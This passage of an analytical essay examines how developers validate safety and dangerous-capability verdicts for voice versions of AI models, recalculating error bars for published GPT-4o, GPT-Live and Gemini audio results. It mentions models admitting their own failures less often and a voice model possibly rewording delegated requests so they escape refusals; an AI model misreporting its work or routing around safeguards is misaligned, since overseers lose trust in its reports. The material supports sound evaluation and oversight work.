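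A developer can create a known difference in scores by adding hints. Suppose adding a crucial fact to each hacking question raises the parent's score from 60% to 70%. The developer then adds the same facts to the spoken questions. If the voice version's score also rises by about 10 points, the spoken test can detect a rise of that size. If it rises by only 1 point, the test might also have missed a real 10-point increase in ability, so the developer shouldn't rely on a pass.

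Harmless tasks can serve as another control. For a biology test, these could be questions about brewing or vaccine storage that match the dangerous ones in length, vocabulary and number of steps. If the parent does well on them in text and the voice version fails them in speech, either the voice version's speech recognition or the test is faulty. The developer might also include an older voice model that it knows to be weaker, to check that the test can detect the difference. Three-arm drug trials use a similar check when they compare a new drug with both an established one and a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial had assay sensitivity, meaning it could detect an effective drug. But a model that passes all the harmless tasks may still have refused the dangerous ones, and hints show only that the test can detect missing knowledge, not missing skill with tools.

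### An allowance for untapped ability

Even after all this, some ability will probably remain hidden. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. The developer can add an allowance $a$ for what the testers missed, so that the voice version passes only if

$$d + 1.645s + a < m.$$

Choosing $a$ is difficult. One option is to assume that good elicitation could raise the voice version's score as much as it raised the text version's. In the two-by-two example, this adds 16 points to the voice score, raising it from 42% to 58%, which would no longer be below a threshold of 55%. The adjusted gap to the parent is then 2 points. It always equals the low-effort gap, because the assumption cancels whatever the testers learned from their high-effort work on the voice version. The assumption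 is reasonable if that work was superficial, but too harsh if the testers worked hard and the score had stopped rising.

Another option is to base the allowance on time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how developers already set safety buffers, either in months or in "effective compute", a measure of how much a model's training has advanced. They then choose a test result that would show the model is still that far from the full threshold. For a voice version, if better prompts and tools have been adding 1.5 points a month to scores on the hacking test and the developer will test again in four months, the allowance would be 6 points.

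The developer can also report how large the allowance would have to be to change the verdict. In the paired hacking example, the upper end of the interval was +1.1 points and the margin was 5, so the comparison with the parent would still pass with an allowance of up to 3.9 points for untapped ability. It would fail with the 6-point allowance. The direct comparison with the threshold can tolerate a larger allowance, up to 13.3 points, because the voice version's upper bound was 61.7% and the threshold was 75%.

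An allowance of 3.9 points is smaller than most of the gaps that Hsu and colleagues measured, so a developer with that result would need good positive controls before claiming that its voice version is no better at hacking than its parent. The margin in this example already includes a reserve of about 5 points, partly for ability that testers failed to draw out of the parent. To avoid counting that risk twice, the allowance should cover only the additional shortfall from testing in speech.

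## What published reports on voice models support

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both extended risk verdicts to voice models. Three of their system cards make five claims about how a voice version compares with something else:

| Claim | Comparison | Scores published? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) behaves as safely in speech | the same model given text | yes |
| GPT-4o's voice is no more persuasive than people | human speakers | yes |
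| GPT-Live (July 2026) behaves as safely or more so | OpenAI's older voice models | yes |
| GPT-Live needs no self-improvement tests | GPT-5.5 Thinking, a text model | no |
| Gemini 3.5 Audio (August 2026) has no material increase in dangerous capabilities | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash | no |

Only the first claim is based on the same tasks in text and in speech. The GPT-Live and Gemini cards include neither a margin nor the number of test prompts, so calculating error bars for the GPT-Live scores requires assuming a sample size.

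### One model in text and speech

GPT-4o uses a single network for text and audio. OpenAI ran its safety tests in both and graded the answers with the same classifier. The model avoided unsafe answers on 95% of prompts in text and 93% in audio, which OpenAI described as strong transfer.

Whether those scores show that the spoken safeguards are not materially weaker depends on the number of prompts and the discordance rate, and OpenAI gives neither beside the scores. For an observed fall of 2 points to pass a non-inferiority test with margin $m$, the number of paired prompts has to satisfy

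$$n > \frac{1.645^2\,(p_d - 0.02^2)}{(m - 0.02)^2}.$$

The discordance rate $p_d$ must be between 2% (if every prompt that failed in text also failed in audio) and 12% (if no prompt failed in both). A plausible guess is 6%.

| Discordance rate | Prompts needed, 5-point margin | Prompts needed, 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 530 |
| 6% | 180 | 1,600 |
| 12% | 360 | 3,200 |

At these sizes, the observed gap would only just pass. Assuming 6% discordance and a true gap of 2 points, a developer would need about 410 prompts for 80% power with the 5-point margin and about 3,700 with the 3-point margin.

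The 5-point margin takes fewer prompts to test but is generous, since it would let the share of unsafe answers double from 5% to 10%. The observed scores already imply a rise of two-fifths, from 5% to 7%. Because of rounding, scores published as 0.95 and 0.93 could differ by anywhere from 1 to 3 points, and a gap close to 3 points would be very unlikely to pass a 3-point margin with any realistic number of prompts.

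GPT-4o avoided refusing harmless requests 82% of the time in audio and 81% in text, so excessive refusal doesn't seem to be raising the spoken score.

The test's use of clean synthetic speech is a bigger worry. OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that poor recordings, background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's behaviour less safe. The 93% may therefore be higher than users would get over a bad phone line. A developer could check by adding noise to the same audio files and rerunning the test.

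OpenAI relied on a non-significant difference when it tested whether GPT-4o works equally well for different speakers. It compared 27 varied voices with three of its own system voices on four ability tests, and found that GPT-4o did "marginally but not significantly worse" with the varied voices. If scores fell on all four tests, chance alone would produce that pattern about one time in 16, assuming the tests were independent and there was no true difference. The tests used the same voices, so they weren't fully independent, but four small falls are still better evidence of a real difference than any one of them alone.

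### New voice models against old ones

For GPT-Live, OpenAI compared the new voice models with the ones behind Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's previous voice feature. Such a comparison can show that talking to ChatGPT has become safer, but not that it is as safe as typing.

The scores below are OpenAI's results for GPT-Live-1 on prompts from real users. The intervals are recalculations that assume 100 independent prompts per model in each category.

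| Category | Old model | GPT-Live-1 | 90% interval for the change, in points | Non-inferior within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | −3.3 to +5.3 | yes |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | +15.3 to +30.7 | yes |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | −7.0 to +7.0 | no |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | −4.6 to +4.6 | yes |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | −14.3 to +2.3 | no |
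| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | +0.9 to +13.1 | yes |

The improvement on illicit behaviour is large enough to detect with 20 prompts per model. The two mental health scores are identical, but a test with 100 prompts couldn't rule out a 7-point fall.

OpenAI described the 6-point fall on emotional reliance as not statistically significant. That is expected with 100 prompts per model (p = 0.23), but the confidence interval extends to a 14-point fall. An observed fall of 6 points would fail a 5-point margin even with more prompts.

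Since the 6-point fall was not statistically significant, OpenAI had at most a few hundred prompts in this category, unless it used a stricter test or widened its error bars to account for related prompts. With more than about 270 independent prompts per model, a fall of that size would have been significant at the usual 5% level. Rounding in the published scores could raise that limit to as much as 390.

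OpenAI made 12 comparisons on real users' prompts, six for each of two models, and only two scores fell. One fall of this size could easily be luck. But GPT-Live-1 scored lower on emotional reliance even though the choice of prompts favoured the new models.

It is also unclear how much of this test required the model to process the users' audio. OpenAI says it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and then judged the response. If the model worked from the transcript, the users' tone of voice did not affect the result.

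OpenAI uses the same reasoning in its reports on text models. For GPT-5.5, it wrote that most declines in safe behaviour were not statistically significant. It did investigate a low score of 0.868 on hate, and traced it to requests to translate disallowed text, which its policies permit. An explanation like this is much more useful than a p-value above 0.05, because outsiders can ask for the prompts and check it.

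OpenAI has since replaced GPT-Live-1 with GPT-Live-1.1, whose system card is listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. kv.by's Russian-language article *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* reports that the new model and its lighter version, Quip, broadly match their predecessors on safety but do worse on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. It doesn't report how large the declines were or whether they were statistically significant. OpenAI intends to look for the causes and improve the scores in later releases.

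If that is right, emotional reliance may have worsened twice in a row. A second 6-point fall on the same prompts would put the score at 0.76, 12 points below Advanced Voice Mode, so OpenAI has good reason to keep the older models as a fixed reference.

OpenAI also tested whether the new models admit their own failures. According to kv.by, GPT-Live-1.1 admitted failures more often than its predecessor on programming tasks but less often with internet access switched off, while Quip showed the opposite pattern. If nothing had changed, we would expect about two rises and two falls by chance, but without the sample sizes we can't rule out that all four changes are real.

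### Capability verdicts without published scores

Safeguard scores at least give outsiders something to recalculate. For dangerous capabilities, the cards for GPT-Live and Gemini 3.5 Audio contain only verdicts.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither GPT-Live model, working without delegation, could plausibly be High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI didn't run the self-improvement tests because both models were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking "across several intelligence evaluations". This is a non-superiority argument that uses general tests in place of the self-improvement tests. It is sound if GPT-5.5 Thinking was below High for self-improvement and the gap on the general tests was large.

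A deficit on general tests is good evidence that GPT-Live is also weaker at AI research only if it is much larger than the error in predicting one benchmark from others. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of newer models from five known benchmarks, their median error was nearly 5 points. A 30-point deficit would therefore be good evidence, but a 5-point deficit would not. OpenAI doesn't say which tests it used or how large the deficit was. If it ran the tests in speech, some of the deficit might also come from mishearing or weaker prompts.

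Google DeepMind makes the same kind of argument for Gemini 3.5 Audio. It had assessed Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it considered its most generally capable models, and found that neither reached any Tracked or Critical Capability Level. It then reported that none of the three audio models had meaningful new capabilities relevant to those levels or performed materially better than the two assessed models. It concluded that the audio models were unlikely to reach a Critical level.

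Neither of the two assessed models is Gemini 3 Pro, the parent on which Google DeepMind built the audio models, so this comparison can't show what the additional audio training did. Suppose the parent scored 40% on a hacking test, a newer reference model scored 50%, and the standard allowed an audio model to score up to 5 points above the reference. An audio model with a true score of 52% would meet the standard despite scoring 12 points above its parent. That is acceptable if the risk threshold is 70%, but not if it is 51%. Outsiders can't tell which case applies without the scores.

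A developer that compares an audio model with two reference models should choose one reference in advance or require the audio model to pass a non-superiority test against both. If passing against either one were enough, the false-pass rate could reach 10%.

Elicitation is especially difficult for these products because two of the three models transcribe speech and the third translates it. If a tester reads out a question about pathogens, the model may write the question down or translate it into French, and a scorer would record a failure. That result would show that the product is hard to misuse by asking it questions, but it would be very weak evidence of what information the underlying network contains. All three models accept text as well as audio, so testers could at least type the questions and try to get the model to answer them.

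### When a formal test is unnecessary

The developers' best defence is that some differences are too large to need a formal test. If a parent solves 60% of hacking tasks and its voice version solves 30%, then even with only 50 separate tasks per model, the 90% interval for the difference puts the voice version at least 14 points below the parent. No plausible margin would change the conclusion.

A lack of tools can also decide a voice model's risk assessment. OpenAI says the GPT-Live models cannot run code and have no broad access to tools except through the models they delegate to. This reasoning holds only while tool access stays restricted, and OpenAI has promised to reassess its cybersecurity safeguards before it enables more tools.

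When the parent text model scores far below a risk threshold, the voice model's scores can also differ considerably from the parent's without crossing it. OpenAI ran most of GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks in text alone, using several elicitation methods, including custom training. Given ten attempts at each hacking challenge, the model completed 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. On tasks that involved copying itself and acquiring resources, it succeeded in none of 100 trials, which puts the true rate below about 3% if the trials were independent. Speech would have changed the verdict only if it made the model far better at hacking, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

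This argument is weaker for knowledge. GPT-4o correctly answered 69% of OpenAI's questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in biological threats, when scored on its most common answer over ten attempts. From a score that high, a much smaller increase would be enough to make the test no longer reassuring. For its medical tests, which it also ran only in text, OpenAI acknowledged that it still had to find out whether performance transfers to audio as refusals had.

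The *GPT-5.5 System Card* describes a sensible general rule for reusing a model's safety results, though its example doesn't involve a new modality. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but does more computation in parallel before it answers. OpenAI treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for Pro, and tests Pro separately where the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. A developer could apply the same rule to a voice version by naming the risks that speech might change.

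The defence is awkward for developers who publish no scores, because a small study can demonstrate a large gap. A formal test therefore takes the least work when it is least necessary. If GPT-Live really is far behind GPT-5.5 Thinking, OpenAI could publish the scores and the number of questions in two lines.

### What delegation adds

A voice model with a lower risk score than the text model is no safer if it can pass questions to the text model. HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* reports that GPT-Live handed web searches and harder reasoning to GPT-5.5 at launch. A risk score for GPT-Live without delegation therefore covers only part of what a ChatGPT user could reach by voice.

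Delegation also makes general benchmark scores harder to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 beat Advanced Voice Mode on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and on BrowseComp, which tests web research. Since GPT-Live delegates web searches to GPT-5.5, much of the BrowseComp improvement probably comes from the text model. If OpenAI allowed delegation on GPQA too, that score is equally poor evidence of what the voice model knows by itself. Either way, a clear improvement over Advanced Voice Mode means OpenAI couldn't just reuse its capability assessment of the older voice model.

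For the combined system, OpenAI assumes that work GPT-Live delegates to another model receives that model's safeguards. This is plausible, but GPT-Live might reword a request and drop the detail that would have triggered a refusal. To test the assumption, OpenAI could type a set of harmful requests to GPT-5.5, speak the same requests to GPT-Live with delegation on, and compare the refusals. If the two systems differed on 6% of requests but had the same true refusal rate, about 150 paired requests would give 80% power for a margin of 5 percentage points, and about 410 would give the same power for 3 points.

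Outside developers need to repeat this test for their own products. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to them in September 2026, and its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* says the model can delegate to whatever models and tools they pair it with.

### Persuasion

For persuasion, which may depend on the voice itself, being weaker than the parent on general tests is little comfort. GPT-4o's card is the only one of the three with persuasion results for both text and voice. OpenAI classed text as marginally medium risk and voice as low, using thresholds it had registered in advance. But the two studies measured different things:

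| | Text | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI produced | articles and chatbot conversations | audio clips and spoken conversations |
| Human comparison | articles by professional writers | a recorded clip or a live conversation |
| Outcome | opinions on selected political topics | hypothetical party preferences |
| Main result | not more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 cases | clips had 78% of the human effect, conversations 65% |

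The voice and text results are not directly comparable. People may hold their party preferences more firmly than their opinions on a single topic, and an AI may find it harder to outperform a person in live conversation than an article. The medium rating for text came from the three cases in which the AI did better than the human writers. If text had been rated on its overall result, as voice was, it would also have looked no more persuasive than people.

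OpenAI's voice study had more than 3,800 participants, whom OpenAI surveyed again a week later. By then, the measured effect on party preference was 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, so little effect remained. These results are useful evidence about whether GPT-4o's voice had a lasting influence. They don't show whether the voice made the model more persuasive than its text, because OpenAI didn't randomly assign people to read or hear the same arguments.

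Persuasion is no longer a tracked category in OpenAI's current framework, so the Safety Advisory Group's verdict on GPT-Live doesn't cover it. Red-teamers looked for scams and manipulation, but the GPT-Live card gives no persuasion scores for text or voice.
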